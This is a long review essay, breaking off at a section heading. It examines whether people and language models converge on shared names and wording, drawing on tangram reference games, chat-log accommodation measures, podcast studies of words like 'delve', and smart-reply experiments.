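The same researchers examined these exchanges more closely in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They gave the recorded instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The models asked for clarification on 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of the instructions. When the researchers separately asked how likely each piece was to be the right one, the models did spread their probability estimates more widely as the instructions became vaguer. But they were hardly less certain when similar pieces were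 present, even though such pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%.

The human partner often can't tell that anything has gone wrong. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the director's point of view and asked how they would respond. When people saw only the model's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling right from wrong. The researchers then added an exact description of the piece the model had chosen, and an expression of doubt whenever the choice was wrong. With these additions, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers had to know which placements were wrong to add the doubt. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to express it, the warnings could do more harm than good.

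This is a serious obstacle to a pact, which depends on one partner accepting the other's description. If a person says "the pink spiral" and the model replies that it has placed the pink spiral, the person has good reason to think they now have a shared name for that piece, even though the model may have picked a different piece.

### A vocabulary that neither side had before

People and models have built a shared vocabulary when all the words were new. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, used Meta's open model Llama 3 70B and an artificial language with words like "watopo" and "pikuku". The language had a separate word for each of 27 items, which differed in shape, colour and number. At first the words followed no pattern, so knowing the word for two green shapes didn't help with the word for three.

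Players learned words for 15 of the items and then used them with a partner for four rounds. One player named an item, and the other picked it out from four. There were 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of one person with Llama, and 15 simulated pairs of Llama with itself. The human players could correctly produce only about 10% of the words they had been taught, and they soon dropped most of what they had learned and made up their own words. Human pairs went from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the last. Human-Llama pairs reached 66%, where guessing would have given 25%.

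Pairs of Llamas often used one word for several items, and only 62% of their words were unique, compared with 84% for human pairs. Their words were also longer than those of human pairs. Mixed pairs' vocabularies were closer to human pairs' in both respects, and in how freely players varied the order of a word's parts. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama was the more flexible partner. It may have been, but a person's habits would show up in any vocabulary they helped to make.

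Llama is older and weaker than GPT-5, and the most likely reason it succeeded where GPT-5 had failed is that the game removed the hardest part of the problem. Instead of pictures, Llama received a prompt listing each item's shape, colour and number, the same features that distinguished the items for the human players. One player could not see a dancer where the other saw a bird. The program also reduced how much Llama had to remember by keeping a list of the current words in its prompt, replacing a word whenever a new one came up for the same item, and noting whether the last exchange about that item had succeeded.

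If that is the reason, the result supports Jones and colleagues' explanation, and a person and a model can agree on what to call things when they already agree on what the things are. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments differ in almost every other way. The average of 66% is also imprecise because it comes from only 15 mixed pairs.

### Whether the overlap depends on the partner

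A pact doesn't have to be short. Brennan and Clark's pairs kept to terms like "the rainbow fish" when "fish" would have done. Long descriptions therefore don't show that models fail to form pacts, though researchers often treat them as evidence of this. A better test is whether the wording depends on the particular partner. High overlap in wording between two models doesn't settle this, because two copies of GPT-5 might use the same words for a figure without ever having talked to each other.

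Wang and colleagues tested for this by creating artificial pairs from real games. They used 45 games between copies of GPT-5 and 42 between people, the latter from an existing collection of recorded conversations called KTH Tangrams. They matched a round from one game with a round from another that was about the same figure, came at about the same point, and was similar in length and outcome. Each match forms what they call a pseudo-dyad, in which both speakers have experience of describing the figure but not with each other. If partners' wording overlaps because of what they have said to each other, the overlap should mostly disappear in pseudo-dyads.

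In the real conversations between people, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used. The 21 artificial human pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total, and most of the pairs had none. The odds that a turn would contain shared wording were 6.85 times higher with a real partner.

For GPT-5, whether the pair was real or artificial made almost no difference, with shared wording in an average of 97.9% of turns in the real pairs and 98.2% in the artificial ones. GPT-5 also shortened its descriptions only slightly when a figure came up a second time, from 72 words to 69, while people cut theirs from 29 to 15. A person might call a figure "the batman", while GPT-5 described one as a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

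In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 151 human pairs saw some tangrams as targets in every block and others only once. They shortened their descriptions more for the tangrams they had already discussed, so fatigue and general practice alone don't explain the shortening.

Wang and colleagues' control is a clear improvement on counting shared words. It shows that the high overlap between copies of GPT-5 is not evidence of a pact, but it doesn't show that they have no pacts. A turn counted as shared if it contained even one common expression, and GPT-5's turns were about 59 words long, compared with about 7 for people. Nearly every turn that long will qualify, whether or not the partner is real. When the researchers measured the amount of shared wording over the course of a game, real GPT-5 pairs shared somewhat more than artificial ones in the middle rounds.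 The model games were also shorter because they ended as soon as a player gave away a figure's hidden label. Each figure came up 1.7 times on average, against 3.9 in the human games.

The rise from 56% to 99% among Jones and colleagues' model pairs is also difficult to explain without some effect of shared history. But a model can learn from history without making an agreement with its partner. After each round, GPT-5 could see which description went with which figure. It might have done just as well with the record of a game between two other copies, in which case the improvement would come from the history, regardless of the partner.

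None of these experiments gave the players a new partner halfway through, which is the test Brennan and Clark used with people. If GPT-5 settled on "the ice skater" with one person and then went back to a fuller description with a new partner, that would be reasonable evidence of a pact.

### Pacts on request

Models can clearly behave as if they had a pact. Developers can prompt them to do this or train them to, as Vaduguru and colleagues did in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) by rewarding a model for being understood and for keeping messages short. Zeng, Paige and colleagues doubt that the prompted behaviour has much in common with the human kind, because the models shortened their descriptions only when told to.

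This objection is only partly convincing. People shorten their descriptions because talking takes effort, and a model has no such reason unless somebody supplies one. An instruction to be brief may have the same effect on GPT-5.5. More importantly, asking for brevity did not give people and GPT-5 shared names. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the model used short labels and a consistent style, but its human partners still picked the wrong figure much more often than people did with each other.

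The experiments therefore give fairly pessimistic results about whether people and the tested models can settle on shared names. The mixed games with pictures used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so the results may not hold for newer models. The experiments also used objects chosen for having no obvious name. When a student and a chatbot discuss a college, "college" and "school" already have familiar meanings, so the student can adopt the chatbot's word without the work needed to agree on a name for a tangram.

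The experiments provide almost no direct evidence about lasting conventions. Each one followed separate pairs through a single session. Nobody checked whether the human players still used a name the next day or passed it on to someone else, and no group of people played with the same model long enough to start expecting one another to use a particular word.

In Wang and colleagues' artificial pairs, however, GPT-5 described a figure in nearly the same words in every game. Its wording could therefore become common without any pacts, if users picked it up.

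## Who adapts to whom during a conversation

In the chat logs researchers have studied, people and chatbots adapt to each other, and the chatbots seem to adapt more. Linguists call a speaker's shift towards a partner's wording or style "accommodation". It is easy to overestimate because two speakers discussing the same subject use many of the same words anyway.

### How people spoke to older computers

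In Brennan's 1996 study, users often switched to the system's word even though their own had worked. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues later ran five experiments, reported in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, in which people took turns naming pictures with a partner. They told participants that the partner was either another person or a computer, but every answer the partner gave was scripted. In both typing and speech, participants tended to reuse the name their partner had given a picture. Because the script couldn't adapt, the participants must have done all the adapting.

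*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reviewed this kind of research and concluded that people generally adapt more to computers than to each other, and that the wish to be understood plays a larger part when the partner is a computer. Chatbots now understand almost any wording, so users might adapt less than they used to.

### ChatGPT and its users in eight languages

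In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured accommodation in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) and users who agreed to share them.

The measure works on any feature that a message either has or lacks, such as the word "code". It takes the chance that a reply has the feature when the previous message had it, and subtracts the chance that a reply has it in general:

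P(reply has it | previous message had it) − P(reply has it)

A score of zero means the previous message makes no difference. A negative score means the speaker tends to avoid what their partner just used.

For example, suppose users send 100 messages, 10 of which contain "code". ChatGPT uses the word in 9 of its 10 replies to those messages, and in 30 of its 100 replies overall. Its score is 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6.

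Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. One set of scores was for the 100 most common nouns, in most languages only those with a synonym, so that the speaker had a choice. The other was for function words, which are small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and negations. For comparison, Blevins scored two collections of English conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday dialogues from websites for English learners, and the Ubuntu collection contains technical support chats. These are the average scores in English:

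| Speaker | Partner | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | User | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| User | ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| Person (DailyDialog) | Person | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| Person asking for help (Ubuntu) | Person | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| Person giving help (Ubuntu) | Person | 0.103 | 0.020 |

ChatGPT scored about three times as high as its users on nouns and twice as high on function words, and it scored higher on both in every language. The users' scores were close to those of people talking to each other. Blevins concludes that people accommodate a chatbot about as much as they would a person, and suggests that the same unconscious habits take over once a machine is fluent enough. The comparison is loose because people ask ChatGPT for different things than they ask strangers in a support channel. The finding also doesn't contradict the older experiments, which instead counted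 how often people reused a particular name for a particular picture.

### Long replies raise the score

The gap between ChatGPT and its users is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the formula gives a higher score to whoever writes more. The "code" example shows this if the counts stay the same but ChatGPT writes first and the user replies. ChatGPT would then use the word in 30 of its 100 messages, users would use it in 10 of their 100 replies, and 9 of those 10 replies would follow a message that contained it. The users' score would be 9/30 − 10/100, or 0.2. ChatGPT's score was three times as high with the same number of matches, only because the word appears in three times as many of its messages.

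In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) analysed English conversations with GPT-4o from a later version of WildChat. The median user message was about 18 words long, compared with 271 for the model.

The scores for separate classes of function words also look like an effect of message length. ChatGPT and its users scored almost the same for prepositions (0.022 and 0.018), which appear in most messages, whether short or long. Their scores differed widely for negation (0.213 and 0.081), which short messages often lack. Length probably doesn't explain everything, though, because users' score for negation was well above the scores in both human collections, which were not significantly different from zero.

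Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 open models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families take over one speaker's turns in existing human dialogues, from the sixth turn on, and compared each model's replies with what the person had actually said. In 79% of the comparisons, the model reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the person had. Post-trained models generally did so less than base models.

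Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, examined the grammar of the same models' replies in DailyDialog. Eberstadt broke each sentence into rules, such as "a noun phrase can be an article plus a noun", and counted how many of the previous turn's rules reappeared in the reply. All eight post-trained models reused more rules than the people they had replaced. But post-trained models also shared more rules with random turns from other conversations than base models did, largely because their replies contained more grammatical structure of every kind. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the post-trained models' lead over people shrank in four of the eight and was no longer detectable in three others.

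The models still responded somewhat to their partner. In all 16, replies shared more grammar with the turn they answered than with a random turn, though staying on the same subject could explain part of this overlap.

### Whether the two sides grow closer

Chen and colleagues used a measure that does not favour the longer writer in the same way. They measured how often each message used ten kinds of function word, then calculated how similar pairs of messages were in those frequencies. They defined users' accommodation as how much more similar a user message was to the GPT-4o message just before it than to a random GPT-4o message from another conversation. They measured GPT-4o's accommodation in the same way, using its replies. The similarity between two messages is the same whichever comes first, so any difference in accommodation between users and GPT-4o has to come from who is responding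 to whom.

In 1,319 conversations of at least five exchanges, the model's score was 0.068 and the users' was 0.037. The model still adapted more, but by a factor of 1.8. Its score matches ChatGPT's function-word score in Blevins's study only by coincidence, since the units are different.

GPT-4o and its users also adapted at different times. GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, with a score of 0.171, and then stayed at a lower, steady level. Users started lower and grew closer to the model by about 0.004 per turn. This increase came entirely from words like "I" and "you", as users moved towards GPT-4o's use of few first-person pronouns and a moderate number of second-person ones.

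The users' trend is slight. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when Chen and colleagues left out the first of the ten turns they analysed. It did not appear in conversations about coding and factual questions, and was strongest in a mixed group that included translation, brainstorming and role-play. Part of the change may occur in any conversation, since people also say "I" less as a phone call with a stranger goes on. A general decline in saying "I" is unlikely to explain all of the change, because it should also have made users more similar to GPT-4o's messages in other people's conversations, and their overall similarity to those messages stayed flat.

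Blevins found no consistent change over the course of a conversation, but the two results are compatible. Blevins's measure records only whether a message contains any personal pronoun, so it misses a drop from five uses of "I" per message to one. It also measures the response to a single message, and Blevins points out that the two speakers' language can grow more alike even if that response stays constant from turn to turn.

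Findings also depend heavily on whether researchers measure wording or meaning. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* covers 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, and again finds that the AI adapts more than the person does. Meaning converged in about 77% of cases, but wording diverged in about 57%.

### A chatbot with a fixed style

Chat logs can't establish that a model's style changed how someone wrote, because users choose what to talk about and the model responds to them. Experiments can test this by giving different people different versions of the same chatbot. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 312 people to a friendly or a direct version of NAVI, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. Each person had up to eight minutes to find an embassy on a map by asking NAVI for directions, and both versions described the same route.

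The friendly NAVI wrote longer messages and used more positive words, but its users did not measurably do either. A comparison of writing style, separate from subject matter, also showed no sign that people had moved towards the style of the version they were using. People did respond to the style in other ways. Users of the friendly version were more satisfied with the conversation, and 76% of them found the embassy, compared with 62% of the others.

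Derner and colleagues also checked whether people who received more of a certain kind of word used more of it themselves. Of the 37 categories of words, 15 showed a reliable correlation. Most of these correlations were positive and small to moderate, with the strongest for work-related words (0.43) and numbers (0.39), but the correlation for conjunctions was negative. These figures don't show who influenced whom, since a user who asks about distances will get numbers in reply.

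The experiment could have missed the sort of accommodation that Blevins measured. If NAVI mentions a lake and users of both versions then ask about "the lake", they have all repeated its word, but the groups don't differ. The experiment does test whether people pick up a model's overall manner, which matters more for the spread of AI-favoured words. They apparently didn't in a few minutes of asking for directions. Longer or more personal conversations might produce a different result, and the pronoun shift with GPT-4o is some reason to expect one.

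### Repeating a word and adopting a name

ChatGPT's high scores seem to conflict with the picture games, in which people proposed names that GPT-5 did not adopt. Jones and colleagues' participants also rated GPT-5 as adapting to them less than human partners did. The studies used different models, but the main reason for the apparent conflict is that repeating a word is different from adopting a name.

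Suppose a user calls a tangram "the dancer", and the model asks whether the dancer is the one with a diamond-shaped head and a raised arm. This reply raises the model's accommodation score because it repeats the user's noun. But if the model describes the same figure two turns later as a diamond above two large triangles, it has not adopted the name.

To adopt the name, the model has to use it for the same figure as the user does. It also has to use the name where it would otherwise have used its own description, even when the user hasn't just said it. Blevins's measure can't detect this because it covers only the next reply and doesn't record what words refer to. Brennan's experiments came closer because "college" and "school" clearly referred to the same thing and the user had already shown a preference for one of them.

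Repetition isn't good evidence of influence. Wang and colleagues found that wording overlapped as often between GPT-5 players that had never played together as between those that had. People can also agree on a name without repeating it. A matcher who hears "the ice skater", says "yes" and picks the right card has accepted the name.

### Many small shifts in one direction

If the model does most of the adapting in a chat, users may well influence the model more than it influences them within that chat. Across a population, the model could have more influence, because it adapts to each user separately and starts afresh in the next chat, while all of its users are adapting to the same model.

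In an invented example, users write a certain word 2 times in every 10,000 words, and the model writes it 20 times. During a chat, the model moves halfway towards its user, to 11. The user then closes a twentieth of the remaining gap, going from 2 to 2.45. The model has moved by 9 and the user by only 0.45, but the model starts its next chat at 20 again. If a million users each have this chat and keep the extra 0.45, that population uses the word over a fifth more than before.

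No single user can have that effect. Someone who writes the word 50 times in every 10,000 would lead the model to use it more in their own chats, but it would still start at 20 in everyone else's. Users also all adjust towards the same model, whereas the model adjusts in many directions because users differ from one another.

A model that adapts to its user influences them less, because a user who gets their own wording back has less to pick up. If the model in the example had stayed at 20, the user would have moved by 0.9, twice as far. So a model that adapts readily should spread its habits more slowly than a rigid one, but it will still spread them if users move towards it at all and keep some of the change after the chat ends.

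## How models' words enter people's own speech

It is hard to tell from published writing whether people keep using a model's words after a chat, because a model may have written part of the text. Unscripted speech is a better test. Someone who says "delve" in conversation is using their own vocabulary, though they may not have learned the word from a model.

Hiromu Yakura, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, became interested in this about a year after ChatGPT's release, when he realised he was using "delve" more, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*. He may have been using the word no more than before and only started noticing it. Yakura and colleagues studied podcasts to find out whether other people's speech had changed. The July 2026 version of their study uses more podcasts and stricter checks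 than the version Scientific American described.

### Finding unscripted speech

People on podcasts often read from scripts, which ChatGPT may have written. Yakura and colleagues started with 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept only those in which at least two people spoke and took turns at least four times during a ten-minute stretch from the middle. This removed monologues, but a scripted news show with two presenters would still pass.

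For the second check, three research assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study listened to short clips from 399 episodes. They counted filler words, hesitations and corrections, and treated about five in 30 seconds as a sign that people were speaking freely. The researchers trained a program on these ratings and ran it on the other episodes. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of audio.

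They also made all the transcripts themselves with the same speech-recognition model. In YouTube's ready-made transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. Another language model then checked what each word meant in context, so that the name Taylor Swift didn't count as a use of "swift".

The screening has an important gap because both checks used only the middle of an episode, and the researchers don't describe removing introductions or adverts. Episodes average about 54 minutes, so a host could read out an introduction written by ChatGPT, talk freely for the rest of the episode, and pass. A "delve" in the introduction would then count as spontaneous speech.

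### What would have happened without ChatGPT

Most words become more or less common over time, so simply comparing speech before and after ChatGPT could mislead. Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method, which economists developed to study events that happen in only one place. For example, economists estimated the effect of California's tobacco-control programme by comparing California with a weighted mix of other states that had shown similar trends before the programme began.

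For "delve", the mix consists of other words. Let *y*₁(*t*) to *y*₁₀₀(*t*) be the logarithms of how often 100 comparison words appear in month *t*. The estimate for "delve" without ChatGPT is

*ŷ*(*t*) = *w*₁*y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*y*₂(*t*) + … + *w*₁₀₀*y*₁₀₀(*t*)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The researchers chose the weights that made *ŷ* follow the actual use of "delve" as closely as possible during the six years before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They then kept the weights fixed and continued the line past that date. The gap between the word's actual use and this line is the estimated effect.

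ChatGPT must not have affected the comparison words themselves. Yakura and colleagues therefore excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If people began to say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become less common, and a control that included it would exaggerate the effect. Scientific American described the controls in the earlier version as weighted synonyms, which would have this problem. The researchers also excluded words that OpenAI's models clearly overuse or underuse, keeping only the half with GPT scores nearest zero. From the remaining words, they chose the 100 whose past use most resembled that of "delve".

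The resulting control is mostly "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). The mix looks odd, but the words only need to match "delve" in how their use rose and fell in the past.

A gap could still appear by chance. To see how often that happens, the researchers ran placebo tests, repeating the procedure on each of the 100 comparison words, which ChatGPT was not expected to affect. For each word, they divided the average squared error after ChatGPT's release by the average squared error before it. In science and technology podcasts, the ratio for "delve" was 4.18, and none of the comparison words had a ratio that high. That gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 placebos.

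The result depends somewhat on how the control is built. The p-value rose to 0.04 when the researchers weighted the words differently, and to 0.05 when they stopped filtering the words by meaning and GPT score.

### How much people's speech changed

Yakura and colleagues measured the share of episodes that contained a word at least once. Their main analysis stops 18 months after the release, in May 2024, when GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 as the default in the free version of ChatGPT. (Use of "delve" later fell back.) These are the average gaps between "delve" and its control in the last six of those 18 months:

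| Type of podcast | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% |
| Education | +32% | −5% to +75% |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% |
| Not restricted to a category | +9% | −15% to +32% |
| Sports | −7% | −40% to +41% |

The effect is clear only in science and technology. It may be almost as large in education and business, but the intervals are too wide to tell. In the general sample, the increase is small enough to be due to chance, so the results for "delve" do not show that English speakers as a whole had changed how they talk.

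Use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts grew by a factor of about 1.5 with or without the ten shows that used the word most, so a few heavy users don't explain the rise.

"Delve" is also just one word, and researchers chose to look at it because it had become notorious. Yakura and colleagues therefore checked whether words that the models favour more strongly also grew more in speech. For each of 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts, they built a control and fitted two connected straight lines to the gap, one before the release and one after it:

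gap(*t*) = *a* + *bt* before the release

gap(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c*(*t* − *T*) after it

Here *T* is the release date and *c* is the change in slope. If ChatGPT made no difference, *c* should be around zero.

Of the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 had a positive *c*, and the evidence was strong for 13 of those. They include "showcase", "innovative", "boasts", "meticulous" and "alongside". The average *c* for all 36 was 0.030, more than twice the highest value that chance would normally produce, and 0.027 without "delve". On this logarithmic scale, 0.027 a year means a typical word in the group had gained only about 10% on its control after 18 months, which makes "delve" an extreme case.

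The relationship with GPT score appears only at the very top of the range. Words that models avoid did not become less common in speech. This makes sense if people learn from the words they encounter, since a user is unlikely to notice that a chatbot never uses a word.

### Other podcasts and conference talks

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied a much smaller collection of 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. From each podcast, they took equal numbers of episodes from before ChatGPT (mostly 2019 to 2021) and after it (2023 to 2025). Using the same shows in both periods is an advantage over Yakura and colleagues' sample, in which the shows could change from year to year.

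They looked for 34 words that had risen sharply in use after ChatGPT's release, according to earlier research, and found 20 of them. Fourteen of the 20 had become more common, five of them significantly. Here are some of the results:

| Word | Uses per million words, before | After | Change | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141% | Yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140% | Yes |
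| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% | No |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | +37% | Yes |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | −18% | Yes |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25% | Yes |

Use of the 20 words rose by about 23% on average, with more weight given to words with more reliable counts. Use of 87 synonyms, included for comparison, rose by about 3%, which is indistinguishable from no change. The synonyms were split almost evenly between rises and falls.

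Anderson and colleagues estimated that the rate of "delve" rose by 47%, very close to the factor of 1.5 in Yakura and colleagues' science and technology podcasts. The rates imply only about 30 uses before ChatGPT and 50 after it, so the increase could be due to chance, but the result is not a failure to replicate. The word remained rare in speech in both studies. Even after the increase, people on Anderson and colleagues' podcasts said it about once in 230,000 words.

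The results for "crucial" conflict. Its use fell significantly in Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, but in Yakura and colleagues' study it was among the words that gained most clearly on their controls. The two studies measured different things, and a word already in decline can gain on its control without returning to its old level. They also cover different periods, with Anderson and colleagues' data running into 2025. Another possible reason is that Anderson and colleagues balanced the number of episodes but not the number of words. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words before ChatGPT and 31% after it, so the habits of one host and his guests could shift the totals.

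*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared writing and speech in more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from three machine learning conferences. It tracked eight words that earlier work had linked to ChatGPT, including "significant", "crucial" and "enhance". At one of the conferences, these words became more common in both abstracts and talks between 2021–2022 and 2024. The increase was smaller in talks, but it was still 5.8 standard deviations above the average for other groups of words with similar frequencies.

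A smaller increase in talks makes sense if part of the change in abstracts comes from text that ChatGPT wrote. But talks are weaker evidence than podcasts because, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, speakers may have used a language model to prepare their talk or slides. Geng and colleagues also relied on the conferences' own subtitles, which mostly used the spelling "ok" in 2021 and 2022 and "okay" in 2023 and 2024. The subtitling software probably changed in between, although this is unlikely to have turned other words into "significant". Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but they too treat those talks as mostly prepared speech.

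### Existing trends and new topics

Anderson and colleagues point out that many AI-favoured words were already becoming more common in writing before ChatGPT. The words might have spread anyway, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the 2000s, and models might at most have sped up the process.

Yakura and colleagues' design deals with much of this objection, which is a good one to raise against a before-and-after comparison. The comparison words have to match any steady rise before 2022, so the control already accounts for it. The researchers also pretended that ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates and recalculated the average change in slope for the 36 words. None of the earlier dates produced an increase as large as the one at the real release date (p = 0.034). Existing trends could explain the results only if the use of many unrelated words had started rising faster at about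 the time ChatGPT appeared.

New topics are a more serious problem, though some cases are easy to spot. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" fell sharply in the podcasts after 2022, while "gpu" and "python" rose, and none of these changes shows the influence of ChatGPT's style. Anderson and colleagues suspect that "align" rose partly because people had begun talking about aligning AI with human values.

The false release dates can't rule out a change in topics, because ChatGPT changed what people talked about at the same time as it began to influence how they talked. Science and technology podcasters had a new subject and might well have called it "innovative" or "groundbreaking" without ever reading a chatbot's answer. Some may also have said "delve" while joking about ChatGPT's frequent use of it. But it's hard to think of a topic that would require "alongside", "boasts" and "meticulous", so new topics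 probably account for only part of the increase.

### An experiment with everyday words

An experiment can remove both problems, because the researcher decides which words a person encounters. Yakura and colleagues ran one in April 2026 with 496 people, nearly all of whom had used a chatbot before. They used 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", "couch" and "sofa", and "fix" and "repair". Each participant was given nine of the pairs, and the chatbot used a randomly chosen word from each.

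In the first phase, participants played a picture game with a GPT-4o chatbot. They saw six pictures and chatted with it to work out which one it was looking at. After learning whether they were right, they recorded a spoken description of the correct picture. Each of the nine words came up in four of the 12 rounds. The chatbot had instructions never to repeat a participant's synonym. If someone asked about a couch and the chatbot's word was "sofa", it had to answer with "sofa".

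Participants then spent three minutes on number and shape problems. Next, without the chatbot, they described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time.

The chatbot's word was chosen at random, so people's existing preferences cancel out. If the chatbot had no influence, the two rates would have been equal, at about 40% each. The chatbot therefore seems to have changed people's choice about one time in six.

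The researchers then asked whether participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 people (3%) had noticed the pattern. In the last phase, participants saw nine pictures and chose which of the two words they preferred for each. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence, so the effect persisted even when they could see the alternative.

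This is strong evidence that people can carry a chatbot's words into their own speech, and that they can do it without realising. But several features of the game probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use:

- Participants described a picture aloud after every round, so they had often practised the chatbot's words themselves. Most people who read a chatbot's answer don't then repeat it out loud.
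- The chatbot never gave way, whereas the chatbots in real chat logs readily repeat their users' nouns.
- Participants were told to imagine another player of the same game. Someone who has just seen "sofa" work 12 minutes earlier has a sensible reason to use it again, much as the partners in a reference game do.

These were also words that almost everybody already used. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" for an afternoon is easier than starting to say "meticulous". The experiment therefore shows how a word like "delve" could enter speech, but not how quickly.

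### Three minutes, twelve hours and a week

Yakura and colleagues describe the result as entrenchment, and the three-minute break partly supports this. Participants had been doing something else and the pictures were new, so they weren't just repeating what they had last seen on the screen. But the break was too short to show that the effect lasts, because a word can be easy to recall for an hour and no longer come to mind the next day.

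Qiu, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical alignment persists across a 12 h interval*, tested whether people keep using a partner's words after a longer delay. Their 82 participants believed they were playing a picture-naming game with a person they had just met, though a computer generated the partner's answers. Sometimes the partner used a word that few people would choose, such as "hamper" for a basket. In the first session, participants adopted the unusual name 34% of the time. Twelve hours later, they still used it 20% of the time, whether or not they had slept. People who hadn't played the game used the unusual names for the same pictures only 3% of the time.

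More than half of the effect therefore survived for 12 hours, which makes it plausible that a chatbot's words would last until the next day. But Qiu and colleagues' participants returned to the same game and the same partner, which would have reminded them of the names. Someone who picks up "sofa" from a chatbot and then talks to a neighbour has no such reminder.

The effects of a single session may be mostly gone after a week. In *Repetition leads to short-term reduction of word frequency and name agreement effects*, Decuyper, Corps and Meyer (2025) asked Dutch speakers to name the same pictures three times in one session. People normally take longer to produce a rare word than a common one, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the session. It was back when the participants named the pictures again about a week later. The experiment measured how fast people named the pictures,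 not which names they chose, so it is only indirect evidence about word choice. Decuyper and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people named each picture six times and the benefit lasted a week.

The number of times a person encounters a word may therefore matter more than the length of any one session. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could see its characteristic words again before the effect of the last exposure has worn off. No experiment has tested this directly with a chatbot, for example by recording people's speech weeks after they stopped using one.

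### Learning the words from other people

A podcaster who says "delve" may have picked it up from an article or a guest rather than directly from ChatGPT. The word's rise in science and technology podcasts could have come from any of these sources, since people in those fields probably use chatbots and read chatbot-influenced text more than most people do.

Neither podcast study recorded who used chatbots or how much. Anderson and colleagues think that separating the possibilities would take a long study that tracks the same speakers' exposure to AI-generated language and changes in their word choices. Yakura and colleagues' experiment shows that people can learn a word directly from a chatbot, but participants didn't then talk to someone who hadn't used the chatbot.

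ChatGPT can change how people speak even when they pick up its words from other people. If a podcast guest got "delve" from ChatGPT and the host got it from the guest, ChatGPT is still the source. The route matters more for whether the change will last, because a word that people learn from one another can outlive the chatbot's use of it. Nobody can tell from the podcasts how much of the rise up to May 2024 came from people learning from one another.

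## How AI assistance changes writing, and whether writing is becoming more uniform

A writer with an AI assistant can accept a suggested phrase with one keystroke, whereas a speaker has to remember a phrase to use it. Readers then take the model's phrase for the writer's own. If enough writers accept the same phrases, readers will see them more often and may come to feel that an email or a paper ought to sound this way. Researchers have good evidence for the early steps, but very little for this last change in readers' expectations, which would turn a common phrase into a convention.

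### Suggested replies

Email and messaging apps offered ready-made answers, called smart replies, years before ChatGPT. By 2017, smart replies made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail, according to *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's first experiment, 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue in a messaging app, and a random half of the participants could use Google's smart replies. These made up 14.3% of all messages, and people who could use them sent about 10% more messages per minute.

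The second experiment varied the tone of the suggestions. Some of the 291 pairs saw Google's smart replies, some saw only positive ones, some only negative ones, and some none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions or Google's. When Hohenstein and colleagues removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences almost disappeared, so the tone of what people wrote themselves had not noticeably changed.

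The first experiment did find a small effect on people's own words. Participants whose partners used more smart replies wrote more positive messages, even when the smart replies they sent were excluded (p = 0.03). But people tend to answer positive messages with positive ones, so this isn't evidence of a lasting change.

### Indian and American writers

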